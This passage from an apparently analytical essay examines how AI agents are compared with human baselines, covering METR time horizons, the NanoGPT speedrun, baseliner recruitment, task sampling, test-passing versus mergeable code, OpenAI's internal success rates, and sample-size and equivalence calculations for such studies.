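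The leaderboard also doesn't show how much effort each entry took. Many competitions last for months, and entrants can copy code that others share, so a medal may have taken an evening or hundreds of hours. Today's agents can also use methods and pretrained models that did not exist when the original teams competed. The medal rate shows how an agent's submissions compare with past entries, but an evaluator can't convert it into human time.

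### Reconstructing the effort behind NanoGPT records

METR's expenditure horizon, a metric measured in dollars, depends on the price of human progress. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors set 82 successive records between May 2024 and April 2026, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The public history includes the code and speed of every record, but not how many hours people spent achieving it.

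METR reconstructed those hours from interviews and a model's estimates. The two contributors it interviewed estimated that six of their records took 142 hours in total. Those records cut the training time by 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort from the code and discussion of each record, which gave 10 hours per 1%. On the six records with both kinds of estimate, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's, so METR multiplied the model's figures by that factor. It settled on about 16 hours per 1%, which gives the price of roughly $2,500.

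Using this price, METR found expenditure horizons for six AI models ranging from $0 (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1) to $3,300 (Claude Opus 4.8). GPT-5.5 reached $2,300. The Decoder notes that METR had not tested several newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR gives a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.62 for the correction factor of 1.58. Multiplying the model's 10 hours by those limits gives a human price of about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. This range mainly reflects variation in the factor across six records. All six came from two people, so they are related in the same way as tasks from one family, and the range is probably too narrow even as a measure of that variation.

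A full interval would also have to account for errors in the contributors' memories. They gave a range of hours for each record. The low ends add up to 105 hours and the high ends to 207. If all their errors went in the same direction, the price would be as low as $1,600 or as high as $3,200. The choice of contributors adds uncertainty, because METR interviewed two of the most productive of 38 contributors, and others may have needed more time for the same gain.

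Unrecorded work could have a larger effect. One of the two contributors estimated about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over a year, separate from the time assigned to 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, compared with the average of 24 hours that METR counted for the six. Adding 28 hours to each of the six would raise the cost to about $4,700 per 1%. That figure still leaves out the research behind ideas that contributors took from published papers. The speedrun history also shows only ideas that worked, as METR (2026) notes in an earlier analysis, so it omits anyone who spent 50 hours without setting a record.

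The interval would also need to allow for different hourly wages and kinds of improvement. By the model's estimates, an original idea took about eight times as much labour per 1% as a borrowed one, so the price depends on which improvements are left to find. Most of these errors would move every agent's horizon in the same direction, and more agent runs would not reduce them. METR's sensitivity-test range of $1,000 to $10,000 per 1% is therefore more realistic than the interval from the correction factor alone.

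This comparison also holds people to a stricter standard than agents. A human improvement enters the records only if the project's maintainer accepts it, whereas METR's horizons count all of an agent's confirmed speedup. The maintainer judged some of the agents' changes too fragile to accept. METR estimates that acceptable changes made up about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the speedup from GPT-5.5.

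Finally, agents may already know the techniques that people later used to beat a public record. METR first started its agents from a record set in November 2024, and Opus 4.7 openly applied techniques from later records. METR discarded those runs as evidence and started again from a March 2026 record. When questioned, none of the models showed knowledge of the records that followed it. The later start reduces contamination but leaves only a few human records for comparison. At least one earlier record also included an AI agent's work.

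## Which people and which tasks a result can speak for

An evaluator who enters an agent in a contest has to accept the contestants who turned up and the tasks the organisers set. Recruiting baseliners and writing new tasks gives more control, but every study still leaves out most people and most tasks. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around the average for the people and tasks that could have been selected, but it does not correct for leaving out the rest, so the study may still be estimating the wrong average.

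The size of the error is

**error = share left out × (average of those included − average of those left out)**

Suppose an evaluator wants to know an agent's success rate on all of a company's programming jobs, but a program can score only 30% of them. The agent passes 60% of the scorable jobs and 30% of the rest, so its true rate is 39%. A test built from the scorable jobs will put the rate at about 60%, which is 21 points too high (0.7 × 30). The 95% interval runs from 30% to 90% with ten tasks, which includes the true rate, but narrows to between 55% and 65% with 385 tasks, which excludes it and leaves the evaluator confident in a wrong estimate.

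### METR's baseliners

The same formula applies to people, but a reader can use it only if the evaluator reports who took part. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report a baseline. They checked 115 human baselines against a checklist of these recommendations and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, although claims of superhuman performance are common.

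METR's baseliners are a useful case because much is known about them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to Witkin, METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 140 baseliners made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks, about four each, and earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses.

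Witkin objects that about three people per task, all from one social network, can't represent software engineers in general. The shared network is the more serious problem, because recruiting another 140 people through it wouldn't correct for whatever is unusual about its members. Having few people per task matters less, because individual differences partly cancel out over many tasks.

Witkin does not establish the direction of this bias. If people in METR's network are faster than the average professional, METR's human times and horizons are too short, which makes AI look worse. But the same baseliners could be slower than the staff of a leading AI company, and the times and horizons would then be too long for a comparison with that staff.

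The pay scheme also gives less incentive to work slowly than an hourly rate suggests. Witkin describes two bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time baseliners spent on it, and the fastest person received a further full hourly rate multiplied by that average. For someone on $100 an hour, with a task that averages two hours, dawdling for an extra hour earns $100 but risks a $200 bonus. If three equally fast people compete, that bonus is worth about $67 to each on average, so dawdling earns slightly more if the engineer has no other work. If another METR task is waiting, the engineer can earn the same $100 on that one, so dawdling only loses money.

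Kwa and colleagues aim to measure how long a task takes someone who knows the field but is new to that particular task. They don't claim to have timed the average software engineer. They also put more weight on the growth of horizons, which a shared error in the human times does not affect. These are good answers to Witkin's complaint about sampling, as long as readers remember the qualification about who was timed.

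### Contractors and maintainers

Familiarity with the code can matter more than general skill. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's code repositories, split one into two, and recorded how long the repository's maintainers needed. They also gave some of the issues to outside contractors from their pool of baseliners. Maintainers scored a solution 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if they could merge it despite minor quibbles, and 0.25 if it needed small changes first.

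| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that crashed | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 1 |
| Reweight runs in a bootstrap | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| One half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 1 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise the difference as 5 to 18 times. The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12, with a 95% t-interval from 5 to 29. This interval applies only to issues in this one repository. The ratio is probably smaller for long tasks, because the time an outsider spends learning the code matters less when the job takes a day. METR's baseliners took about as long as expected on the two SWE-bench issues that annotators had rated at one to four hours.

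The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never fully completed the commenting task in about 30 runs, although a maintainer did it in under five minutes. Those failures would be very strange for a task rated at five minutes but are unsurprising for one rated at an hour and a half. However, the contractors and agents had different difficulties. Contractors often lacked knowledge of the tools, and one had to ask about DVC, a program for tracking versions of data. The models had that knowledge but struggled with the wider context of the code.

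If the ratio of 12 held for longer tasks, a horizon of 12 hours in contractors' time could therefore be about one hour in maintainers' time. Both figures would be correct. A company needs the contractor figure to decide whether an agent can replace outside contractors, and the maintainer figure to decide whether the agent can take over work from its own experienced staff.

### When stronger people get the harder tasks

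An evaluator who needs successful attempts will be tempted to send the hardest tasks to the best engineers. Assigning tasks this way can distort a comparison even if the engineers as a group are representative.

Suppose a typical engineer needs one hour for the easy tasks in a suite and eight for the hard ones, and the strongest engineers work twice as fast. If typical engineers do the easy tasks and the strongest do the hard ones, the evaluator will record one hour and four hours, so the hard tasks will seem four times as long as the easy ones rather than eight times.

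The same problem affects success rates. If the strongest engineers pass 70% of the hard tasks, typical engineers would pass 40%, and an agent passes 50%, a baseline of only the strongest engineers will make the agent appear 20 points behind people, even though it is 10 points ahead of typical engineers.

More attempts under the same arrangement can't reveal the problem. An analyst might fit the model

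**log time = task difficulty − person's speed + noise**

If the analyst adds the same amount to the difficulty of every hard task and to the speed of every strong engineer, the model predicts the same times, so the data can't determine how much of the result comes from the tasks and how much from the people.

To separate them, some people from both groups have to attempt the same tasks. If the noise in log times is 0.78, METR's figure for its own baseliners, ten attempts from each group on shared tasks will measure the difference in speed to within a factor of 2, and 30 will measure it to within a factor of 1.5. Assigning tasks at random among everyone qualified to do them avoids the problem, though a cryptography task still has to go to someone who knows cryptography.

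### Baseliners who use AI

The standard also changes if the people in a baseline use AI. METR forbade AI tools for HCAST but allowed them for RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues note that this may have made the human scores on RE-Bench too high.

When baseliners use AI without reporting it, the error in a time horizon depends on which tasks the AI speeds up. Suppose two tasks each take an unaided person four hours, and an agent can do one of them. Its success rate at four hours is 50%, so its horizon is four hours. If the baseliners secretly use a similar AI, they finish the task that AI can do in one hour and still need four hours for the other. The agent then passes the task timed at one hour and fails the one timed at four, so a fitted curve would put its horizon at about two hours. Human time would also appear to predict AI success perfectly, even though the unaided times were the same for both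 tasks.

Strict monitoring prevents participants from using AI, but the resulting baseline measures a way of working that some developers now refuse to adopt. Allowing AI shows more realistically how professionals work now, but the standard will then rise with each new model, so matching AI-assisted engineers is harder for an agent in 2026 than it was in 2024. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator enforces it and reports which tools people used.

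### What list the tasks came from

A pollster can draw names at random from an electoral register. Statisticians call such a list a *sampling frame*, and a random draw from it justifies treating the people polled as a sample of everyone on the list. A suite of agent tasks usually has no corresponding list.

METR's original suite combined 97 tasks chosen from HCAST, the seven in RE-Bench and 66 very short ones. The short tasks came from a set of 71 that were written without running any AI models on them, which prevented the writers from deliberately favouring or penalising AI. METR then dropped the tasks that more than one baseliner failed. This is a sensible way to remove faulty questions, but it also makes the remaining set easier for people than the original 71.

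Nobody keeps a register of all software work. Companies keep their tasks private, and much of what engineers do is never written down as a separate task. Even a complete list from one company's issue tracker would need heavy filtering, because an outsider has to be able to understand each task, the evaluator has to reproduce its computer environment, and a program usually has to score the result. Someone also has to show that the task is possible. METR had someone complete each task in its original suite at least once, and that person was sometimes a METR staff member working outside the baseline conditions.

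Evaluators also choose tasks by difficulty, because a task that every model passes, or that every model fails, doesn't help tell the models apart. A random sample of tasks from an engineer's week might be mostly too easy or too vague to be useful.

Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which the resulting tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores them, they involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it. Lee adds that real tasks often depend on other tasks, their goals can change partway through, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

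To test how much this matters, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness". At the same task length, models did worse on the messier ones. Witkin points out that no model in the study passed more than 30% of the messier half and argues that this should have been the headline result. Kwa and colleagues reply, in effect, that success rose at a similar pace in both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. Both observations are correct, but the first is about how often models succeed and the second is about how fast they improve. Even the messier half consists of self-contained tasks with automatic scorers, so it can't show how agents do on work that METR had to exclude.

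Tasks in a suite can also differ from new work by having published solutions. Witkin reports that about 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST set have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. But most models' horizons changed little when METR left out its public tasks, so memorised answers are probably not the main reason for the results.

Some studies come closer to having a sampling frame. SWE-bench Verified filters real issues from 12 repositories, so its results can at least be generalized to the clear, automatically checkable issues in those repositories. For AI research, OpenAI has classified its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. An evaluator can't draw random tasks from a list of categories,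 but can use it to find categories that a task suite doesn't cover. If a suite has no tasks from the first phase, its results can't support claims about choosing research directions, even if it has many coding tasks.

### Passing the tests and producing usable code

Automatic scoring affects nearly every task in most suites, and METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 measured how much it can miss. METR used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

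The agent's code passed those tests 38% of the time, with an interval of ±19 points. METR then reviewed one run on each of 15 issues by hand and judged that the maintainers could not have merged the code from any of these runs without substantial further work. Every run reviewed had at least three of five kinds of fault: wrong core behaviour, too few tests, poor documentation, bad formatting, and other code quality problems.

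Even runs that passed the maintainers' tests needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, about a third of the time the maintainers had originally spent. METR calls these repair times very rough.

None of the 15 runs produced mergeable work, which puts the 95% upper limit on the mergeable share at 18%, clearly below the 38% that passed the tests. But only four of the 15 had passed, and zero out of four is compatible with maintainers accepting up to 53% of passing solutions. The study is therefore good evidence that tests overstate how much work is usable, but it gives only a weak estimate of the size of the gap. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, the agent's software was basic, and the model is now old.

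A comparison between agents and people depends on whether the tests are equally lenient with both. If human baseliners also submit code that passes the tests but needs half an hour of cleaning up, the gap between agents and people may be about right even though both success rates are too high. Maintainers would have merged three of the four contractors' solutions in METR's own repository, so careful human review might have widened the gap in people's favour at that time. This is weak evidence, because there were only four solutions and they came from a different repository.

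Human review adds noise. When Kwa and colleagues had several people score the same solutions, maintainers' scores correlated with one another at 0.88–0.91, and contractors' at 0.50–0.60. If the correlation is 0.9 for maintainers and 0.55 for contractors, it would take the average of seven or eight contractors' scores to be as consistent as one maintainer's. Contractors also took longer, averaging eight minutes per solution compared with three and a half for maintainers. A few hours of review by someone who knows the code is therefore much more useful than many outside opinions.

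### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, using models released up to 2025. The horizons are out of date, but the differences between kinds of task are informative.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
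| Using a computer through its visual interface | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

An agent with a two-hour horizon on software could thus have had a horizon of only one to three minutes when it had to click through ordinary programs. Inaccurate mouse clicks may be one reason, since they occurred in 75% of the failures examined in the paper on OSWorld, a test of computer use. Adding more software tasks would have made METR's software horizon more precise but would not have revealed this gap.

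The human times behind these comparisons are much less reliable than those in METR's own suite. For mathematics contests, METR estimated how test-takers should divide a three-hour exam among its 15 questions. For another mathematics test, one researcher, Thomas Kwa, attempted questions himself. Several benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR had to assume a slope of 0.6 for the curve. Such errors could not easily explain the 40- to 100-fold difference, but a twofold difference between two benchmarks would mean little.

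A horizon also requires longer tasks to be harder for AI. METR left out benchmarks where, for most models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% (a slope below 0.25). On one video test, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.14. At that slope, the 50% horizon would be over 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the test.

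Such a figure would be extremely sensitive to errors in the success rate. Near the horizon, a five-point error shifts the estimate by a factor of 1.26 when the slope is 0.6, and by a factor of 2.7 when it is 0.14. METR suggests that the percentage score is more informative in these cases.

Video length is a poor proxy for how long a task takes a person, since people can skip to the relevant part. Price can also be a poor proxy. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, o1's success was not significantly related to a job's pay, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer.

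The clearest case of human time failing to predict model performance is GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The time people needed predicted GPT-4 Turbo's results fairly well but barely predicted those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR lists errors in the answer key as one possible cause. When a model answers nearly everything correctly, faulty questions could account for a large share of its remaining failures, and those questions can be quick or slow for people to answer.

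### OpenAI's internal figures

Developers can study the tasks their own staff give to agents instead of inventing them. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help had risen from 23% to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, as the next table shows. The table mixes broad categories with narrower tasks, and three of its figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

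| Kind of work, August to October 2026 | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

These tasks are real work, which is a great advantage over a benchmark, but they don't provide a human baseline. The two-to-four-hour band is based on estimates of human effort, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If those estimates are as noisy as the ones by METR's researchers, a task estimated at three hours could take a person anywhere from 23 minutes to 23 hours.

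The success rates also depend on judgment. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether an agent had succeeded, and it left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose the classifier was unsure about 30 of every 100 tasks and found success in 46% of the other 70. The rate for all 100 could be from 32% to 62%, depending on how many of the 30 uncertain tasks succeeded. OpenAI has since updated its method, so the September and November figures are not directly comparable.

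The success rate also depends on what counts as help. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If half of the successes still needed help in October, agents would have completed about 70% of such tasks when help was allowed and 35% without it.

Researchers also choose which work to delegate to agents, and OpenAI warned that these choices may have changed, EconoTimes reports. In a hypothetical case, researchers delegate only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing serving code, with the success rates in the table. If monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who come to trust their agents may instead give them harder work, in which case the real improvement was larger than the reported one.

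The two bands are enough to estimate a very rough time horizon. Their midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. A logistic curve through October's 46% and 35% has a slope of 0.46 per doubling and crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes.

METR's November measurements put the best public models at up to 27 hours, about 12 times OpenAI's estimate of 2.2 hours. The average ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times in METR's repository is also about 12, though the exact match is a coincidence because both figures are so uncertain. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know the code, much of the gap could come from comparing the models with different kinds of people. Vague instructions, stricter judgments of success and tasks that can't be scored automatically probably also contribute.

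In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam treats the gap as evidence that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He finds 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the benchmark-based predictions were 33 and 41 times as long. He acknowledges that specialists can be up to ten times as fast as METR's baseliners but argues that this is too little to explain the difference.

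The direction of Naam's argument is persuasive, but the size of the gap is less certain. He bases his predictions on models' scores on a general index, not on METR's own measurements. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart that he cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. The models at OpenAI in October were newer, so the gap for comparable models was probably more than 15-fold.

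An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as described. If one task in ten is like this, an agent has to pass 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.46, that cuts the 80% horizon to about a third. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for such tasks, but the adjusted figure depends heavily on how many there are. They affect the 12-fold gap at 50% less.

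### What a consistent suite can measure

Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Kwa and colleagues accept many of the same limitations but think that testing every model on the same tasks, in the same way, still shows how fast AI is improving. They disagree partly about whether the relationship between the benchmark and real work stays constant.

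Let k be an agent's horizon on real work divided by its horizon in the suite. If k is always one twelfth, the suite's horizons are far too long for real work, but both horizons double at the same rate. If k changes, the rates differ:

**doublings per year on real work = doublings per year in the suite + yearly change in log₂ k**

For example, if horizons in the suite double every four months while k halves every two years, real horizons double 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 times a year, or once every 4.8 months. Results from a suite could therefore give a fair idea of the pace of progress over a single year but overstate progress considerably in the long run.

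In its comparison of tests with human review, METR raises the possibility that models improve fastest on tasks that a program can score, because developers train them with rewards from automatic scorers. This could cause k to fall. There is some evidence against this, since success rose at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of METR's suite, and horizons for computer use grew about as fast as those for software despite being far shorter. However, driving improved much more slowly. All these comparisons except driving come from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier for AI than real work in the same field.

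OpenAI's figures provide a rare check against real tasks. By the rough calculation above, the horizon on these tasks grew from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time on its own tasks is 3.6 months. At those rates, k would have fallen by about a third between March and October. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew more slowly than predicted from the benchmarks. But a change in what researchers delegated could produce or conceal a difference of this size, and success rates from only two months can't establish a trend.

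The defenders have good evidence that agents have improved quickly at well-defined software and research tasks, because OpenAI's success rates on real work also rose sharply. The critics are right that a 27-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do half the three-day jobs at an AI company. OpenAI estimated that its agents still failed about two thirds of the jobs that would take a person four to eight hours.

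## Study designs that match the claim being made

Comparing an agent with five engineers on 20 particular tasks is much easier than showing that it matches AI researchers in general. A wider claim requires the evaluator to choose more of the tasks and people at random, because random selection is what justifies extending a result to those outside the study.

### Four claims, from narrow to wide

| Claim | What to sample at random | What would refute it |
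|---|---|---|
| The agent beats these people on these tasks | No tasks or people, but the agent needs repeated runs | More runs that remove the lead, or a faulty scorer |
| It beats people like these on tasks of this family | Tasks from the family, and people from a defined pool | People doing better on a new random set from the family |
| It beats skilled professionals on software tasks that take four hours | Task families, tasks of that length within them, and professionals from many sources | People doing better on new families, or a different group of professionals doing better |
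| It does AI research as well as researchers | Kinds of research work, then projects, then tasks, with people who do each kind of work | A substantial kind of research work on which researchers clearly do better |

Refuting a claim that an agent outperforms people on average requires enough new tasks for the confidence interval to exclude a lead for the agent, so a single new task on which people win is not enough.

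RE-Bench and PaperBench directly support only claims about their own tasks, because nobody drew those tasks at random from a larger list.

To make a claim about a family of tasks, the evaluator needs a list of those tasks to sample from. For a single code repository, the evaluator could list every issue from the past two years that a program can score, then draw 50 at random. The claim would cover only that repository, so poor results on another would not refute it.

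A claim about four-hour software tasks needs many task families, because even fifty issues from each of two repositories would be weak evidence about software in general. It also needs a varied group of people. Nobody keeps a register of skilled engineers, but an evaluator could recruit from several employers, freelance platforms and open-source projects, and report the gap between the agent and the people from each source. If the agent is ahead of freelancers but behind maintainers, the claim about "skilled professionals" is too broad. Such a split is quite possible, since METR's maintainers needed only about a twelfth of the contractors' time when working on the maintainers' own code.

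Claims about AI research as a whole also depend on which kinds of work the study includes. The six success rates that OpenAI reported for different kinds of work average 52%. If those six were a random sample of all kinds of research work, the 95% interval for the average would run from 30% to 73%. Adding more tasks of the same six kinds would not narrow this interval, because it already assumes that OpenAI measured each rate perfectly.

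An average success rate also doesn't show how much faster research would go. If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 55% as long, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. A claim about the pace of research therefore needs data on how much time each kind of work takes.

Hong's test of AI models on Epoch AI's work tasks and Naam's analysis of AI companies' internal data are evidence against the broadest claim, but neither refutes a claim limited to well-defined software tasks.

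### How many tasks a 10-point gap requires

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent's success rate on four-hour software tasks differs from that of professionals. As in the earlier example with 70 attempts, the gap between agent and people has a standard deviation across tasks (τ) of 0.35, the within-task variance for people (σ²) is 0.20, and the agent makes enough runs that its noise is negligible. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 percentage points.

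The estimated gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, 80% of studies will cross it. The true gap must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, and the variance formula from earlier gives the number of tasks:

**T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + σ²/n) / gap²**

This comes to about 253 tasks with one attempt each, or 148 tasks with three attempts each (about 445 attempts in total). Three attempts per task is cheaper if building a task costs more than about two attempts, which is likely for most agent tasks.

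Halving the gap a study must detect roughly quadruples the number of tasks required. With one attempt per task, detecting a 20-point gap takes 63 tasks, while detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,010.

These figures hold only if the tasks are independent. If the tasks came in families like METR's, with a correlation of 0.5 within families, the evaluator would need about 490 tasks to match 253 independent ones.

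They also assume that a different person makes each attempt. If each person instead attempts five tasks, only one person attempts each task, and stable differences in skill have a variance of 0.05, the evaluator needs about 410 tasks and 82 people. With fewer than 40 people, no number of tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

The variances are assumptions too, and a small pilot can't estimate them precisely. Even if a pilot with 30 tasks matched the assumed variance exactly, the required number of tasks could be anywhere from about 160 to 460, based on the pilot's 95% interval for the variance. A sensible plan is to recalculate the number partway through the study from the spread of the gaps, without looking at their average, so that the evaluator can't stop just because the result looks good.

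Few researchers who study professional developers do a power analysis. Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 54 papers on how developers and other technical experts deal with security, and only 9.3% included one. The 20 studies that reported enough detail to calculate power had, on average, a 74% chance of detecting a large effect, 46% for a medium one and 13% for a small one.

They followed the convention that a small effect is 0.2 standard deviations. In the plan above, the observed gaps have a standard deviation of about 57 points, so a 10-point gap is only 0.18 standard deviations. The security studies mostly compared groups of people rather than tasks, so their power figures don't transfer exactly. But the figures suggest that a study of ordinary size would probably miss a gap this small.

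Ortloff and colleagues suggest *sequential analysis* as one way to use fewer participants. Researchers check the results at planned points and stop early if the effect is already clear. Each check needs a stricter threshold than a single final test would, because repeated checks make it more likely that a significant result will appear by chance.

### Showing that an agent and people are equal

Suppose a study has 20 tasks with one person on each, and the agent scores 2 points higher than the people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −25 to +29 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but the agent could still be far ahead or far behind. If it were really 10 points behind, a study of this size would fail to detect the gap nearly nine times in ten. Ortloff and colleagues warn that readers may take such results as evidence of no effect.

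An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the agent and the human baseline differ by enough to matter. Before the study, the evaluator chooses a margin within which differences don't matter, such as 10 points. The study shows equivalence only if the results rule out both that the agent is 10 or more points behind and that it is 10 or more points ahead. With a 5% error rate for each of these one-sided tests, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −10 and +10 points.

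If the true gap is zero and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of showing equivalence, the number of tasks is

**T = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (τ² + σ²/n) / margin²**

This gives about 276 tasks with one attempt each. The standard error is then 3.4 points and the 90% interval extends 5.6 points on either side of the estimate, so the estimate has to be within 4.4 points of zero.

A small real difference makes equivalence harder to show. If the agent is 3 points ahead, the same study has only a 64% chance of showing equivalence, and restoring that chance to 80% takes about 407 tasks. An evaluator who expects the agent to be slightly better or worse should plan for more tasks.

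| Aim, with an 80% chance of success | Tasks with 1 attempt each | Tasks with 3 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 20-point gap | 63 | 37 |
| Show that the agent is less than 10 points behind, if truly equal | 199 | 117 |
| Detect a 10-point gap | 253 | 148 |
| Show equality within 10 points, if truly equal | 276 | 162 |
| Detect a 10-point gap at p < 0.005 | 429 | 252 |

A company deciding whether to replace contractors with an agent may care only that the agent is not much worse. That requires just one of the two tests, so 199 tasks are enough.

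The equivalence margin should depend on the decision the study will inform. Equivalence within 30 points would be easy to show but almost meaningless, while showing it within 5 points would take about 1,100 tasks. An evaluator who can't collect enough data for a useful margin should report the interval and avoid calling the agent "human-level".

With enough tasks, a difference can be both statistically significant and small enough to count as equivalent. If the agent leads by 4 points on 1,000 tasks, the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 7.5 points, which excludes zero but stays within the equivalence margin.

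### Assigning people to tasks

If 60 engineers each attempted 100 tasks, the study would need 6,000 attempts. *Partly crossed assignment* instead gives each engineer a small set of tasks that partly overlaps with other engineers' sets. With three engineers per task, 100 tasks need 300 attempts, or five per engineer.

1. Before anyone sees the tasks, record which fields each engineer is qualified to work in.
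2. For each task, draw three people at random from those who are qualified and have fewer than five tasks.
3. Redraw if someone gets two tasks from the same family, or if the same people keep ending up together.
4. Put each person's tasks in random order, so that practice and tiredness don't affect some tasks more than others.
5. Keep a record of every assignment, including those that people decline or abandon.

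The overlaps let an analyst separate the effect of a task's difficulty from the effect of a person's speed. If Ana and Ben attempt one task, and Ben and Chloe attempt another, the analyst can compare Ana with Chloe through Ben. A comparison based on one such chain would be very imprecise, but 300 attempts provide many chains. The assignments must link everyone, directly or through others, or the study splits into groups that the analyst can't compare.

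Using many people also reduces the error from differences in skill. With the variances assumed above, 60 engineers making five attempts each give a 95% interval of about ±10 points for the average gap. Three engineers attempting all 100 tasks each would also make 300 attempts, but the interval would be at least ±27 points.

The approach is easiest with short tasks. Xu and colleagues collected three to five answers to each of 1,886 questions from just over 420 people, or roughly 13 to 22 answers per person. If each task takes a day, an evaluator may get only two or three answers per person.

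Some tasks need specialists, so the evaluator can't randomly assign tasks to everyone from a single pool. The evaluator can instead link the groups through shared tasks that members of both can attempt. Suppose security specialists and general software engineers both attempt ten shared tasks, with three people from each group on each task. If the specialists take 60% as long on average, the evaluator can divide their times on the other tasks by 0.6 to estimate how long those tasks would take engineers who had the specialist skills but worked at the general engineers' pace.

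With 30 attempts per group, that ratio is accurate only to within a factor of about 1.5, as calculated earlier. Adding specialist tasks won't reduce the error. The shared tasks should range from easy to hard, because specialists may be faster only on hard ones.

Shared tasks can also link studies from different years. If the evaluator keeps ten tasks private and gives them to each new group of baseliners, the evaluator can tell whether a new group is faster than earlier ones, perhaps because its members are more skilled or use better tools.

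### Choosing tasks near the expected 50% point

A study of time horizons should concentrate on tasks close to the length at which the agent is likely to pass half the time. The evaluator can first estimate that length from a few cheap agent runs.

Suppose pilot runs suggest a horizon of eight hours. The evaluator draws 25 tasks at random from each of four length bands, 2–4, 4–8, 8–16 and 16–32 hours, which gives 100 tasks centred on the expected horizon. If the tasks are independent and the success curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the estimated horizon will have a 95% chance of being within a factor of 1.6 of the true one. Spreading the 100 tasks evenly over all lengths from one minute to 32 hours would widen that to a factor of 2.1.

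The pilot might be wrong. If the true horizon is 32 hours, at the end of the range, the factor rises from 1.6 to 2.7. The evaluator should therefore test the agent on half of the tasks first and, if it passes nearly all of them, choose longer tasks for the second half.

Some much shorter tasks are still worth including to check the shape of the curve and whether the agent fails trivial tasks. They also matter if the evaluator wants to report an average success rate. A sample concentrated around eight hours doesn't represent a company where most jobs take 30 minutes, so the average should weight each band's success rate by that band's share of the company's work.

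Long tasks make this design expensive, since a single attempt at a 16-hour task costs $2,400 at $150 an hour.

### Timing a random subset to correct the guesses

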